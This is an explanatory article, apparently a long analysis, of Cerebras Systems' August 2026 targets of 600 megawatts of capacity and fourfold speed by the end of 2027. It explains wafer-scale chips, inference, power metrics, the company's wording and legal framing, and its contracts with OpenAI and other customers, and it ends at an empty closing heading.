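# Cerebras's targets for the end of 2027: 600 megawatts of computing capacity and fourfold speed

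## Cerebras, its wafer-sized chips and computing measured in megawatts

Cerebras Systems is an American company that makes computers for artificial intelligence. It uses a whole silicon wafer, about the size of a dinner plate, as a single processor, whereas other chipmakers cut each wafer into dozens of chips. Its machines can train AI models, but most of its growth now comes from inference, or running a trained model to answer requests. In August 2026 the company said it expects to provide 600 megawatts of computing capacity by the end of 2027, with systems that have four times the speed and twenty times the throughput of its current ones. These figures are hard to interpret without some background on the machines, because speed and throughput are different quantities and a megawatt measures electricity rather than computing.

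### The company

Cerebras was founded in 2016 and is based in Sunnyvale, California. Its shares began trading on the Nasdaq on May 14, 2026. The company sold 30 million shares at $185 each, raising about $5.55 billion. *Cerebras CEO says AI chip demand is ‘not speculative’* (Nolan and Goldman, 2026) ranked the listing among the largest by American technology companies in years.

Cerebras sells machines, which customers install in their own data centers, and rents out computing from its own cloud. According to the prospectus for its share offering, cloud customers either reserve a fixed amount of computing and pay for it whether or not they use it, or pay as they go, for instance by the amount of text the model handles. In 2025, hardware brought in $358 million of the company's $510 million revenue, and cloud and other services brought in $152 million. By the third quarter of 2026, cloud and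 other services were bringing in more than hardware, $142 million against $69 million, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Cerebras Systems CBRS Q3 2026* (2026).

Cerebras now talks about megawatts because of its shift toward renting out its machines. A customer who buys a machine provides the building, electricity and cooling for it, but when Cerebras rents one out, it has to provide them itself. Its largest contract, with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is for 750 megawatts of computing.

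### How a model answers a request

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word, so a 300-word answer is about 400 tokens. The model is a very large set of learned numbers called weights. It answers a request in two stages.

The first is prefill, in which the model processes the prompt. All the prompt's tokens are available from the start, so the processor can work on many of them in parallel, and its arithmetic speed is usually the limit. Prefill produces the KV cache, a store of intermediate results that the model uses to generate each later token. The cache grows with the length of the conversation, and each user needs a separate one.

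The second stage is decode, in which the model writes the answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. For every token, the processor goes through the weights again (or, in many recent models, only the weights used for that token). With a single user, it fetches each weight from memory, does about two arithmetic operations with it and moves on to the next. The arithmetic units are idle most of the time, and the rate at which memory delivers the weights limits how fast the model can write.

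Prefill and decode strain different parts of a machine, so an operator can run them on different processors, which the industry calls disaggregated inference. When it launched its newest system, Cerebras (2026) proposed using its own machines for decode and chips from AMD or Amazon for prefill. In such a data center, the other maker's chips use part of the electricity.

### Speed and throughput

Speed is the number of output tokens per second that one user receives. Throughput is the total across all the users a system serves at once. On a given machine, increasing one usually reduces the other.

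An imaginary machine needs 10 milliseconds to read a model's weights once, plus a quarter of a millisecond of extra work for each user. Each pass through the weights produces one token for every user, so a single 10-millisecond read serves them all. But each user also has to wait for the extra work done for the others.

| Users at once | Time per pass | Speed (tokens per second, each user) | Throughput (tokens per second, all users) |
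|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.25 ms | 98 | 98 |
| 40 | 20 ms | 50 | 2,000 |
| 200 | 60 ms | 17 | 3,333 |

Going from one user to 200 multiplies total throughput by 34 but cuts each user's speed to about a sixth. *Cerebras — Faster Tokens Please* (Xie, Nanos and Kan, 2026), an analysis for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, compares choosing between throughput and speed to choosing between a bus and a Ferrari. Some customers pay more for speed. Anthropic charged six times the normal price for a mode of its Claude Opus 4.6 model that promised 2.5 times the speed.

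Better hardware can raise both speed and throughput, so a promise of four times the speed and twenty times the throughput is not contradictory. But the throughput multiple depends on the speed at which it is measured. Xie and colleagues compared Nvidia's GB300 NVL72, a rack of 72 graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most AI work), with the company's older H100 chips. The newer rack had 20 times the throughput at 40 tokens per second for each user, and 100 times at 120 tokens per second. A claim of "twenty times the throughput" is therefore definite only if it specifies the speed and the machine used for comparison.

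### One chip from a whole wafer

The equipment that prints circuits onto silicon can expose only about 858 square millimeters at a time, which limits the size of an ordinary chip. Cerebras prints the same pattern 84 times, in a 12-by-7 grid, and runs wires across the gaps where other manufacturers would cut the chips apart. The current version of this wafer-scale engine, the WSE-3, measures 46,225 square millimeters, which Cerebras says is 58 times the area of a chip in Nvidia's B200.

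A chip that large always has defects, so Cerebras makes the processing cores very small and includes spares. The wafer has 970,000 cores, of which 900,000 are in use, and the wiring goes around the faulty ones. Xie and colleagues report that nearly every wafer is good enough for a working machine.

About half of the silicon is memory, which is the source of the chip's speed. The WSE-3 has 44 gigabytes of SRAM, memory built from transistors on the processor itself. SRAM is very fast, but it is expensive and takes up a lot of room per bit. GPUs have only a little of it and keep a model's weights in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of denser memory chips that sit next to the processor in the same package. HBM holds far more, but the data has to cross from one chip to another. Cerebras gives the WSE-3's memory bandwidth, the rate at which the cores can read from memory, as 21 petabytes per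 second. It says this is 2,625 times the bandwidth of the B200, which implies about 8 terabytes per second for the B200.

A rough calculation shows how the difference in bandwidth affects decode. A model with 70 billion weights, at two bytes each, occupies 140 gigabytes. A B200 needs about 17.5 milliseconds to read them, so it can generate at most about 57 tokens per second for a single user. Splitting the model between several GPUs or storing the weights more compactly raises this limit. At the WSE-3's bandwidth, reading the weights takes less than 7 microseconds, which would allow 150,000 tokens per second. Actual speeds are lower because the arithmetic and the communication between chips also take time. Xie and colleagues put Cerebras's actual speeds in the thousands of tokens per second, faster than any they measured on GPUs.

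The drawback of this design is its limited memory capacity. A wafer holds 44 gigabytes, while a single GPU package can hold up to 288 gigabytes of HBM, more than six times as much. Cerebras therefore spreads a 140-gigabyte model over four wafers. Each wafer stores and runs some of the model's layers, then passes a small intermediate result to the next. Only 150 gigabytes per second can leave a WSE-3, a sixth of what one of Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs can exchange with its neighbors, which rules out any scheme in which the wafers constantly exchange large amounts of data.

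The users' KV caches must share the same 44 gigabytes, and for large models this becomes the main constraint. Xie, Shan and Chu (2026), in *Cerebras's Next Generation CS-4*, estimate that DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model with 1.6 trillion weights, needs at least about 20 wafers to run with its full context of a million tokens, and about 40 to serve 256 requests at once. That is more than $20 million of equipment and about a megawatt of power for one copy of the model. The SemiAnalysts' earlier article compares 24 of Cerebras's machines with five of Nvidia's GB300 racks. The racks together hold about 100 terabytes of HBM, while the 24 wafers hold about one terabyte of SRAM. A GPU system can use the extra memory to serve many more people at once, but more slowly.

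Newer manufacturing processes won't add much memory. The first wafer-scale engine had 18 gigabytes of SRAM, the second had 40 and the third has only 44, because SRAM cells have almost stopped shrinking while other circuits continue to shrink. Cerebras could devote more of the wafer to memory, but only by giving up cores. It is also exploring whether it can bond a second wafer of memory onto the first, which Xie and colleagues regard as technically risky.

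HBM is scarce, and Cerebras (2026) said in its second-quarter results that avoiding it is one reason the company can expand production quickly. This advantage is relevant to the 2027 targets.

### Three generations of machine

The CS-3, the system Cerebras used most until mid-2026, contains one WSE-3 with its power supplies and liquid cooling. The CS-4, launched in August 2026, is a full rack with three wafers of the same basic design, which take about twice the power and run at about twice the clock speed. Cerebras plans the CS-5, with a new generation of wafer, for the second half of 2027.

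The CS-4 has three wafers instead of the CS-3's one, which complicates comparisons between the two systems. A table by the hardware site ServeTheHome shows the CS-4 with six times the memory bandwidth and three times the SRAM of the CS-3. Per wafer, the bandwidth has doubled and the SRAM has stayed at 44 gigabytes.

### Why megawatts

A data center's grid connection, transformers and cooling plant limit how much power its machines can use. This equipment takes longer to build than the machines and outlasts several generations of them, so landlords lease space by the kilowatt or megawatt. A company can sign a lease in 2026 for megawatts to be delivered in 2027, before it has chosen the machines. Cerebras notes in its prospectus that electricity is also the largest operating expense in AI computing. Counting chips would be useless for comparing Nvidia's racks with Cerebras's wafers, but both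 can at least be measured by the power they use.

A megawatt is a million watts. It is a rate of energy use, much as liters per second is a rate of flow. Drawing one megawatt continuously for a year uses 8,760 megawatt-hours, about as much as 800 American homes use in that time. When a company describes its capacity in megawatts, it means the most power it can draw, and the actual draw at any moment may be lower.

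It also matters whether a figure in megawatts refers to IT power, which the computers draw, or facility power, which the whole site draws, including cooling, lighting and losses in the electrical equipment. Facility power divided by IT power is the power usage effectiveness, or PUE. A site with no overhead would have a PUE of 1. At a PUE of 1.25, a site that takes 100 megawatts from the grid has 80 megawatts for its computers, while a site with 100 megawatts of computers takes 125 from the grid. An announcement of "100 megawatts" could refer to either site, and the second has a quarter more machines.

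Cerebras's cooling probably gives a hall full of CS-3s a higher PUE than a hall of comparable Nvidia racks in the same climate. The CS-3 produces so much heat in one piece of silicon that it needs cooling water at about 21°C. To provide it, a large refrigeration plant at the company's Oklahoma City data center first chills water to 5°C. Xie and colleagues point out that Nvidia's racks accept water as warm as 45°C, so for much of the year their operators can use outside air for cooling and leave the chillers off.

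The amount of computing a megawatt yields varies, even when all the power goes to IT equipment. In the imaginary machine above, the number of users alone changed the output by a factor of 34, while the power draw would have changed by much less. The output also depends on the hardware. A CS-3 draws roughly 25 kilowatts, so a megawatt runs about 40 of them, ignoring the supporting servers and the network. Xie and colleagues estimate that a CS-4 rack draws 125 to 135 kilowatts, or about 43 per wafer. A megawatt would then run about 23 wafers, each twice as fast as the one in a CS-3, and together they would do only slightly more work than the 40 CS-3s. Xie and colleagues therefore see at best a small improvement in performance per watt. Cerebras puts the gain in throughput per watt at up to tenfold, based on internal benchmarks and projections.

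## What Cerebras said in August 2026 and what it commits to

Cerebras published the 600-megawatt figure in its second-quarter results on August 12, 2026. Its executives gave the speed and throughput forecasts on a conference call the same afternoon. Andrew Feldman, the chief executive, repeated those forecasts to Reuters around the launch of the CS-4 on August 18. Press coverage of the launch combined the figures, and some of it changed the meaning of the 600-megawatt figure.

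### The results release

Cerebras gave the capacity figure twice in the release. In the headlines at the top, it announced "600 MW of data center capacity now under contract." Further down, it reported an increase to more than 600 megawatts "live and under contract for delivery by the end of 2027." The second description shows that the total includes both data centers that were already running and ones that Cerebras had signed for but not yet received. Cerebras did not say how much was live, so from the release alone, it could have been 50 megawatts or 500.

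Both wordings describe contracts that existed in August 2026. The only forecast in them is the delivery date.

Cerebras also said it had increased its "pipeline of data center opportunities to gigawatts," but gave no exact number or dates. A pipeline consists of sites that a company is considering or negotiating for. Even two gigawatts would be more than three times the 600 megawatts under contract, but the pipeline doesn't count toward that figure because Cerebras had not signed for it.

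The release includes neither the fourfold speed nor the twentyfold throughput. It lists a throughput gain of "up to 5x" from running prefill on AMD's chips and decode on Cerebras's own.

### The conference call

In the machine-translated English transcript in Zhitong Finance's *Cerebras Systems (CBRS.US) Q2 Conference Call*, Feldman tells analysts that Cerebras had secured more than 600 megawatts over the previous seven months, all of it either online or due before the end of 2027. He adds that this is far less than the company needs.

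Feldman also forecast that for the next few years each year's new system would be twice as fast as the last, and that throughput would rise more than 20 times within 18 months. Bob Komin, the chief financial officer, forecast four times the company's current speed and more than 20 times the throughput by the end of 2027. That deadline is slightly earlier than Feldman's, since 18 months from the call would be February 2028. When an analyst asked about a twentyfold gain for the wafer-scale engine by the end of 2027, Feldman confirmed it.

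The translation is unreliable on multiples. In it, both executives forecast that revenue will more than double in 2027, but an analyst on the same call refers to their forecast that it will more than triple. The release also uses "more than triple," and Investing.com's *Cerebras shares plummet 16% after results fail to impress investors* attributes that wording to Komin. The error probably arose because Chinese often expresses a tripling as growth "by two times," which is easy to mistake for a doubling. A similar error could have distorted the speed target, but it can be checked against Feldman's English remarks to Reuters. The Next Web's *Cerebras launches the CS-4, its first multi-wafer system* quotes him as expecting to get "four times as fast between now and the end of 2027," with "20 times more throughput."

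### How the capacity figure changed in the retelling

*Cerebras CS-4 Makes the Rack the New Chip*, by the technology research firm Futurum, kept the company's wording almost intact, describing more than 600 megawatts as "live or under contract for delivery by the end of 2027." Techzine's *Cerebras launches CS-4 for faster AI inference*, which draws on Reuters, instead said the company "expects to deliver 600 MW of compute capacity" by then.

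The natural reading of the release is that developers and landlords deliver data centers to Cerebras, while in Techzine's version Cerebras delivers computing, presumably to its customers. An empty hall with working power and cooling would count only under the release's wording. Feldman may have made the stronger claim to Reuters himself, so the change isn't necessarily a journalist's mistake. But the stronger claim goes beyond what the company put in writing.

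It is a short step from there to calling the 600 megawatts "deployed," which would require even more.

| Wording | What would have to be true on December 31, 2027 |
|---|---|
| "Now under contract" (Cerebras, headline) | Nothing new, since the contracts were already in place in August 2026 |
| "Live and under contract for delivery by the end of 2027" (Cerebras, main text) | Cerebras has received all the sites it was counting |
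| "Expects to deliver 600 MW of compute capacity" (Techzine) | Machines that can use 600 megawatts are in place and available to customers |
| "Deployed" | The machines are installed and running, with no allowance for empty halls or racks awaiting tests |

Cerebras could meet the second condition and miss the third. If a developer hands over a large site in December 2027, Cerebras still has to install, connect and test its machines before customers can use them. Feldman similarly told analysts on the call that signing a contract was far from the end of the work and that Cerebras had people on its sites every day.

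### What could count toward 600 megawatts

Cerebras did not specify whether the 600 megawatts is IT power, which runs the computers, or facility power, which also covers cooling and other overhead. If it is facility power, a PUE of 1.25 would leave 480 megawatts for the computers. Data center landlords often lease space by IT power, so a total added up from leases could plausibly be IT power. But Cerebras has also been acquiring and building sites, and it might count those by their grid connection.

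It is also unclear whose buildings count toward the 600 megawatts. Feldman said on the call that the machines for Amazon Web Services will go into Amazon's own data centers. Customers who buy hardware also put it in their own buildings. The 600 megawatts probably excludes both, because Feldman presented it as space that Cerebras had secured and then discussed the growth of the company's own cloud. If so, many more Cerebras machines could be running at the end of 2027 than 600 megawatts can power.

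To meet demand in 2026, Cerebras temporarily leased some of its own systems back from customers and used them to serve its cloud. Zhitong Finance's transcript does not make clear whether the live part of the total includes these systems. Komin expected to phase them out over the following quarters, so if Cerebras did count them, it will need other capacity to replace them by the end of 2027.

Some of the power will also go to other companies' chips. AMD announced that Cerebras plans to install AMD's Helios systems, which are racks of GPUs, in Cerebras data centers. Feldman confirmed on the call that Cerebras would buy these racks for its own cloud. Dividing 600 megawatts by the power draw of a CS-4 therefore gives only an upper limit on the number of Cerebras racks, even if all 600 megawatts are IT power.

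### Four times as fast as what?

Cerebras had not yet launched the CS-4 when Komin forecast four times the "current" speed on August 12, so the natural baseline is the CS-3. Feldman's "between now and the end of 2027" is more ambiguous because he said it around the time of the launch. If he meant four times the speed of the CS-4, which Xie and colleagues put at twice the speed of the CS-3, the target would be eight times the CS-3's speed.

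The CS-3 is the more likely baseline because it fits the rest of the roadmap. Feldman forecast a doubling each year, with the CS-4 in 2026 and the CS-5 in the second half of 2027, which would make the CS-5 four times as fast as the CS-3. If the baseline were the CS-4, the CS-5 alone would have to deliver the fourfold gain, twice what Feldman had forecast days earlier. With the CS-3 as the baseline, the CS-4 already provides one of the two doublings, and meeting the target depends on the CS-5 providing the other on time.

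Neither executive tied the speed target to a particular model, though speed depends on which model a system runs. Cerebras reported in August that it was running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 750 tokens per second. A fourfold increase would be 3,000 tokens per second on the same model under comparable conditions. A faster result on a smaller model would be much weaker evidence that Cerebras had met the target.

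The fourfold speed target almost certainly describes the newest system, not the average one. Komin linked it to research and product plans, and Techzine applies it to future systems. Cerebras will have had at most six months to install CS-5s by the end of 2027, so many of the machines in its data centers will probably be older. For example, a fleet divided equally between machines running at one, two and four times the speed of a CS-3 would average about 2.3 times. It would therefore be a mistake to read the August statements as a promise of 600 megawatts of machines all four times as fast, or to multiply the capacity by the twentyfold throughput gain.

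### Before and after August

Cerebras wrote in August that it had increased its capacity "to" more than 600 megawatts, which implies that the earlier figure was lower. By then, the company urgently needed more capacity. Dina (2026), in *Cerebras stock falls as a building shortage bites*, reported in June that a shortage of data center space had squeezed the company's margins and that its shares had fallen 10%, even though revenue had nearly doubled.

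The release clearly presents the 600-megawatt figure as a total. Taken literally, Feldman's remark that Cerebras had secured more than 600 megawatts in seven months would mean that it added all of this in 2026, on top of what it already had. His list of running and contracted sites on the call would fit that reading, because it omits Oklahoma City, where Cerebras has a data center, but the list may just be incomplete. The release is the safer guide, especially as Feldman's remark is available here only in translation.

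Cerebras reported its next results on November 12, 2026. Wheatley (2026), in *Surging AI chip revenue and Microsoft deal boost Cerebras Systems stock*, reported that the company had signed Microsoft as a customer, with revenue expected to begin in the first quarter of fiscal 2027, and that its order backlog had grown from $25 billion to $26 billion. Feldman told analysts that the company was evaluating financing options. These are reasons for Cerebras to seek more space, but they do not show whether it kept the capacity figure at 600 megawatts, raised it or reworded it.

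Even a higher figure for contracted capacity would be weak evidence that the original sites were on schedule, because it rises when Cerebras signs for a site, long before anyone can use it. If the company signed new contracts for 200 megawatts in a quarter, the total would rise even if several older projects had fallen behind. Live capacity, reported separately, would be a much better measure of progress.

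### What the forecasts bind Cerebras to

Cerebras calls its expectations about growth, deployments and data center capacity "forward-looking statements," which American securities law treats differently from statements of fact. Its head of investor relations cited the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 at the start of the August call. That law generally protects a company from investor lawsuits over a forecast that turns out wrong, if the company identified it as a forecast and gave meaningful warnings about what could go wrong. Even without such warnings, investors have to prove that the company knew the forecast was false when it made it.

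The protection does not cover statements about the present. If Cerebras had not secured more than 600 megawatts by August 12, its claim that this capacity was "now under contract" would have been false when made, and warnings about the future would not excuse it. Investors who sued would have a much weaker case if the contracts were real but some sites came online only in 2028. The speed and throughput targets are entirely forecasts.

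Among the usual warnings in the release, Cerebras lists risks that bear directly on these targets, including its ability to secure enough data center capacity and capital, and the effect of failing to meet its obligations to large customers such as OpenAI. It also disclaims any duty to update its forecasts unless the law requires it. If the company learns in early 2027 that a site will be late, it doesn't have to issue a correction just because of its August forecast, so a lack of updates wouldn't confirm that the target is on track. Other rules, such as those for quarterly reports, may still require it to disclose a serious delay.

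The way Cerebras submitted the release also limits its liability. Cerebras' *Form 8-K* (2026), which it used to submit the release to the Securities and Exchange Commission, describes the release as "furnished" rather than "filed," which is routine for quarterly results. Section 18 of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 lets investors sue if they relied on a misleading statement in a filed document, but it does not cover furnished documents. The general ban on securities fraud still applies.

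A customer's right to computing by the end of 2027 would come from its own contract with Cerebras, not from these statements, and the contract's dates and amounts can differ from the company's public targets. A late data center might put Cerebras in breach of its contract with the customer waiting for it, even if missing the August forecast had no legal consequences.

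## The customer contracts the capacity is meant to serve

OpenAI has the largest claim on Cerebras's data centers. It has agreed to buy 750 megawatts of computing capacity, with deliveries running through 2028. Cerebras expects to have 600 megawatts by the end of 2027. Whether that is enough depends on how much of OpenAI's order is due by then and how many other customers need capacity in the same data centers.

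### What OpenAI agreed to buy

Cerebras and OpenAI signed a Master Relationship Agreement in December 2025 and announced it the following month. According to the prospectus for Cerebras's share offering, Cerebras must deliver 750 megawatts of inference computing in batches from 2026 through 2028, and OpenAI must buy it, along with services such as joint engineering work. OpenAI takes each batch for three or four years and can extend that to five. It pays for each batch from delivery, whether or not it uses the machines.

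OpenAI has a firm order for 750 megawatts, though The Energy Mag describes the commitment as "up to" that amount. OpenAI also has an option on another 1.25 gigawatts, to be installed by the end of 2030, which would bring the total to 2 gigawatts.

Published values for OpenAI's contract with Cerebras differ by a factor of two. In January 2026, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Signs $10 Billion Deal With Cerebras for AI Computing* put it at more than $10 billion, citing people familiar with the matter. In April, when Cerebras filed for its share offering, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported the company's own figure of more than $20 billion. The difference probably comes from a low January figure rather than growth in the contract. Cerebras already had $24.6 billion of contracted future revenue on December 31, 2025, according to the investment platform MicroVentures. If OpenAI's share had been only $10 billion,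 other customers would have had to order more than $14 billion of computing from a company whose revenue that year was $510 million.

Besides paying fees, OpenAI reimburses Cerebras for certain data center costs, and Cerebras makes almost no profit on these pass-through charges. In the second quarter of 2026, it recorded $14.5 million of pass-through revenue against $14.1 million of costs. Reimbursement protects Cerebras's margins if the data centers turn out to be expensive, but it doesn't protect them from delays.

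### The loan and the warrant

OpenAI also helped pay for the expansion by lending Cerebras about $1 billion in January 2026, at 6% interest, with repayment due by the end of 2032. Cerebras can repay in cash or by supplying computing, hardware or services, and OpenAI waives the interest on any amount not repaid in cash. Scheduled repayments are made in equal installments over three years, starting once Cerebras has delivered the last tranche of the first 250 megawatts.

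On June 30, 2026, Cerebras listed $736 million of the loan's $918 million book value as current liabilities, which are mostly debts a company expects to settle within a year. If Cerebras were repaying the loan in equal installments over three years, only about a third would be current. It may be planning to repay much of the loan early, perhaps by providing computing, which would also save it the interest.

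In December 2025, Cerebras issued OpenAI a warrant, a right to buy shares at a fixed price. It covers 33.4 million nonvoting shares at $0.00001 each, which would be worth about $6.2 billion at the offering price of $185. OpenAI earns the shares in stages as it meets purchasing milestones and as Cerebras's market value rises, and it can earn all of them only by buying the full 2 gigawatts. The warrant is in effect a volume discount of about $3 million per megawatt if the $6.2 billion is spread evenly over 2 gigawatts, although the stages may not be even and the value changes with the share price.

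The warrant also gives OpenAI a reason to remain a customer. It expires five business days after OpenAI no longer has any binding purchase commitments or payments to make under the agreement, even if that is long before the normal expiry in 2035.

### What happens if Cerebras is late

The agreement sets dates by which Cerebras must deliver minimum amounts of capacity, spread over a specified number of data centers, so a single site would not satisfy it even with enough total megawatts. If Cerebras misses the dates, or if its service is unreliable enough, OpenAI can terminate part or all of the agreement, and Cerebras might owe OpenAI service credits, refunds or damages.

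Termination could make the loan due at once, with interest, unless the cause was OpenAI's failure to fix its own serious breach. OpenAI could also take control of any loan money still in the bank account. Cerebras would keep paying for the data centers. It warns investors that it has little ability to end its data center contracts early, and that these contracts often include substantial damages and generally last longer than its contracts with cloud customers.

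A short delay probably wouldn't lead OpenAI to cancel, because fast computing is scarce and a site that opens two months late is still more useful to OpenAI than no site. A missed date would matter more if OpenAI had come to want less computing than it ordered. Normally it would have to pay for all 750 megawatts anyway, but a late tranche could release it from that obligation.

### 600 megawatts against 750

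Most accounts of the agreement give only the total and the final year. Claw Times, a small news site, cites the April filing in reporting an even split of 250 megawatts a year from 2026 through 2028. This report alone would be weak evidence, but the loan terms in the prospectus also refer to an "initial 250 MW," which confirms a first block of that size. The even split is a reasonable assumption, though the exact dates could differ.

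| End of year | Due to OpenAI so far | Cerebras's expected capacity | Left for everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 250 MW | No published target | Unknown |
| 2027 | 500 MW | 600 MW | 100 MW |
| 2028 | 750 MW | No published target | Unknown |

On this schedule, OpenAI would need 500 of Cerebras's 600 megawatts at the end of 2027, leaving 100 megawatts for all other customers in Cerebras's own data centers. Cerebras would have to supply OpenAI with another 250 megawatts during 2028. To do that without reducing other customers' capacity, it would need 850 megawatts by the end of 2028. Even if it gave OpenAI all 600 megawatts, it would be 150 megawatts short. This explains why Cerebras was looking for gigawatts of further sites in August 2026, when it had already signed for 600 megawatts.

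The margin of 100 megawatts also depends on whether each figure is IT power or facility power, which Cerebras hasn't specified for its 600. The order is for "AI inference compute capacity," which sounds more like IT power but doesn't settle the question. At a PUE of 1.25, the possibilities are far apart:

| IT power left for other customers at the end of 2027 | If Cerebras's 600 MW is IT power | If Cerebras's 600 MW is facility power |
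|---|---|---|
| If OpenAI's 500 MW is IT power | 100 MW | 20 MW short |
| If OpenAI's 500 MW is facility power | 200 MW | 80 MW |

In the worst case, 600 megawatts would not be enough for OpenAI alone. Cerebras seems unlikely to be planning for that, since it has kept signing other cloud customers, but only the company can rule it out, by defining what the 600 megawatts covers.

OpenAI could also run some of its computing outside Cerebras's data centers. Bloomberg reported in January that Cerebras would host the capacity, but the prospectus says Cerebras's mix of hardware and cloud revenue will depend on how OpenAI chooses to receive it. If OpenAI took some of it as hardware and put the machines in another company's building, they would count toward the 750 megawatts without using any of the 600.

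### What a megawatt costs OpenAI

Dividing $20 billion by 750 megawatts gives about $27 million per megawatt. This is a useful benchmark, but it can't be compared directly with prices in other contracts.

Cerebras values its agreement with OpenAI at "more than" $20 billion over several years. At $20 billion, OpenAI would pay about $6.7 million per megawatt per year if it keeps every tranche for four years, or about $8.9 million if it keeps every tranche for three. It is unclear whether the total includes the data center costs that OpenAI reimburses. The warrant lowers what OpenAI effectively pays.

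The average also doesn't account for differences between the machines each megawatt powers. OpenAI's first tranches will probably consist largely of CS-3s, while those of late 2028 could consist of CS-5s. If Cerebras achieves anything like the gains it forecasts, a megawatt delivered in 2028 will generate far more text than one delivered in 2026. If the price per megawatt stays the same, most of the benefit would go to OpenAI as cheaper tokens. If later tranches cost more, the $27 million average doesn't show the increase.

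The yearly price allows a rough check on the delivery schedule. If OpenAI has 250 megawatts at the start of 2027 and 500 at the end, with steady deliveries in between, it would average 375 megawatts and pay Cerebras between $2.5 billion and $3.3 billion for the year. In August 2026, Cerebras forecast core revenue of $880 million to $890 million for 2026 and planned to "more than triple revenue in 2027." Three times the 2026 forecast is about $2.7 billion from all customers.

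The two are compatible, since "more than triple" has no upper limit, but they fit together better if much of OpenAI's capacity arrives late in 2027 or if the 2026 deliveries slip into 2027. Capacity delivered in December would count fully toward the year-end 500 megawatts but bring in hardly any revenue that year. Delivering that late would also leave Cerebras no time to recover from a construction delay before the deadline.

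### Remaining performance obligations

Companies that sell under long contracts report their remaining performance obligations (RPO), which is contracted revenue they have not yet earned by delivering. RPO excludes options, such as OpenAI's option on 1.25 gigawatts, and any future spending by pay-as-you-go customers.

Cerebras's remaining performance obligations were $24.6 billion at the end of 2025 and $25.4 billion on June 30, 2026. A quarter later they were about $26 billion, as Wheatley reported in November. MicroVentures attributes a significant portion of the 2025 figure to OpenAI without giving a percentage. OpenAI had only just signed its contract for $20 billion or more, so nearly all of that revenue was still to come, which puts its share at a rough minimum of 81%. The true share is probably higher, because at 81% other customers would account for $4.6 billion, nine times Cerebras's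 2025 revenue. The accounting treatment of the warrant and the reimbursed costs could change the percentage somewhat, but OpenAI would still account for most of the total.

The backlog has grown slowly since then, by about $1.4 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Cerebras recorded about $585 million of revenue in the same period, some of which came out of the backlog. New contracts therefore added roughly $1.4 billion to $2 billion, less than a tenth of what OpenAI had ordered in one agreement.

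This comparison is a little unfair to the newer customers because, as of August, the total excluded AWS and other hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies. Their contracts could add to it later. The rise to $26 billion in the third quarter is too small to include another order on OpenAI's scale. It may not include Microsoft, since RPO is measured at the end of a quarter and Cerebras announced the Microsoft deal in November.

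Remaining performance obligations (RPO) are evidence of demand, but they give little indication of whether Cerebras can meet it. Cerebras's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $211 million. At that rate, the company would need about 31 years to fulfill its $26 billion backlog, so nearly all of the backlog depends on capacity that was not yet generating revenue.

Cerebras expects to recognize the revenue over several years, according to MicroVentures. Revenue from each tranche is spread over the time OpenAI can use it. A three-year tranche delivered in 2026 would end in 2029, and a four-year tranche delivered at the end of 2028 would end at the close of 2032. Revenue should therefore peak after 2027, once all 750 megawatts are running. Sacra's *Cerebras*, a profile by the private-company research firm, cites a Morgan Stanley projection of $8 billion in revenue for 2028, mostly from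 OpenAI. With steady deliveries that year, OpenAI would have 625 megawatts on average and pay $4.2 billion to $5.6 billion at the minimum price. Reaching $8 billion would therefore require either a higher price or several billion dollars from other customers.

### Amazon, Oracle and Microsoft

Amazon Web Services (AWS) does not use any of the 600 megawatts, because it is putting Cerebras machines in its own data centers. The companies signed a term sheet in March 2026 and had a definitive agreement by June 23, according to MarketBeat's *Cerebras Systems Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*. The term sheet was binding on price, exclusivity and minimum capacity. AWS begins with a lease of several years and receives a warrant for up to 2.7 million shares at $100 each, but most of the conditions for earning the shares involve purchases well beyond that lease.

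Cerebras expects its machines to be available in the first quarter of 2027 through Bedrock, Amazon's service for using AI models from many developers. Amazon's customers could then use the machines without Cerebras having to find a building to house them. However, Amazon competes with OpenAI for machines, because Cerebras has to fill both companies' orders from the same production lines.

It is less clear how Oracle and Microsoft fit into the capacity plans. ServerNews's Russian-language report *Microsoft стала третьим клиентом-гиперскейлером Cerebras* ("Microsoft has become Cerebras's third hyperscaler customer," 2026) counts AWS and Oracle as the first two. It adds that Feldman promised to give details of the Microsoft agreement in 2027.

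How much of the 600 megawatts each company needs depends on where its machines go. If the companies follow Amazon's example and put the machines in their own buildings, they need none of it. If they rent from Cerebras's cloud, they need part of the roughly 100 megawatts that OpenAI leaves. Cerebras expects its first revenue from Microsoft in the first quarter of 2027. That would be easier to achieve by supplying machines for Microsoft's own data centers than by renting capacity to it, because Cerebras should only just have finished delivering OpenAI's first 250 megawatts by then.

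Before any of these agreements took effect, customers could already buy access to Cerebras's cloud through online marketplaces run by Amazon and Microsoft. Amazon or Microsoft handles the sale, but the customer's requests run on machines in Cerebras's cloud, so these sales do use Cerebras's own capacity.

### The Abu Dhabi customers and the smaller ones

Until OpenAI signed, Cerebras depended on two customers in Abu Dhabi. G42, a technology group, accounted for 85% of revenue in 2024 and 24% in 2025. The Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) accounted for another 62% in 2025, or about $316 million. Cerebras treats the two as related parties under accounting rules, so adding the university spread its risk less than it appears from the percentages.

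G42 and MBZUAI both paid large sums in advance for machines, which helped Cerebras finance its early production. G42 also received warrants to buy about 3.5 million shares at a cent each and exercised all of them by April 2026. Machines that the two customers bought for their own sites don't count toward the 600 megawatts. But Cerebras said in its prospectus that it expected a substantial portion of future revenue to come from selling cloud capacity to OpenAI, G42 and MBZUAI. Any such capacity in Cerebras's data centers would use part of the 600 megawatts, and the company has not published the amount.

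The smaller cloud customers use this capacity almost by definition. In the second quarter of 2026, Cerebras signed capacity agreements with Cognition and Lovable, which make AI tools for writing software. Its other customers include the payments company Block, the design software maker Figma, the drugmaker GSK and AlphaSense, which sells research tools to financial analysts. CrowdStrike, a security company, uses Cerebras to run language models that inspect network traffic in transit. Sacra also lists Notion, the coding assistant Cline and Meta's service for developers who use its Llama models.

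These companies matter to Cerebras because they bring in revenue from outside OpenAI, but they are less dependable than a customer with a fixed multi-year order. Some pay only for what they use, and Cerebras warns that many of its cloud customers are startups that need a lot of capital and may fail. But if several of them did well at once, they could easily need more than 100 megawatts between them, and Cerebras would have to turn business away or find more space.

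### Dependence on OpenAI

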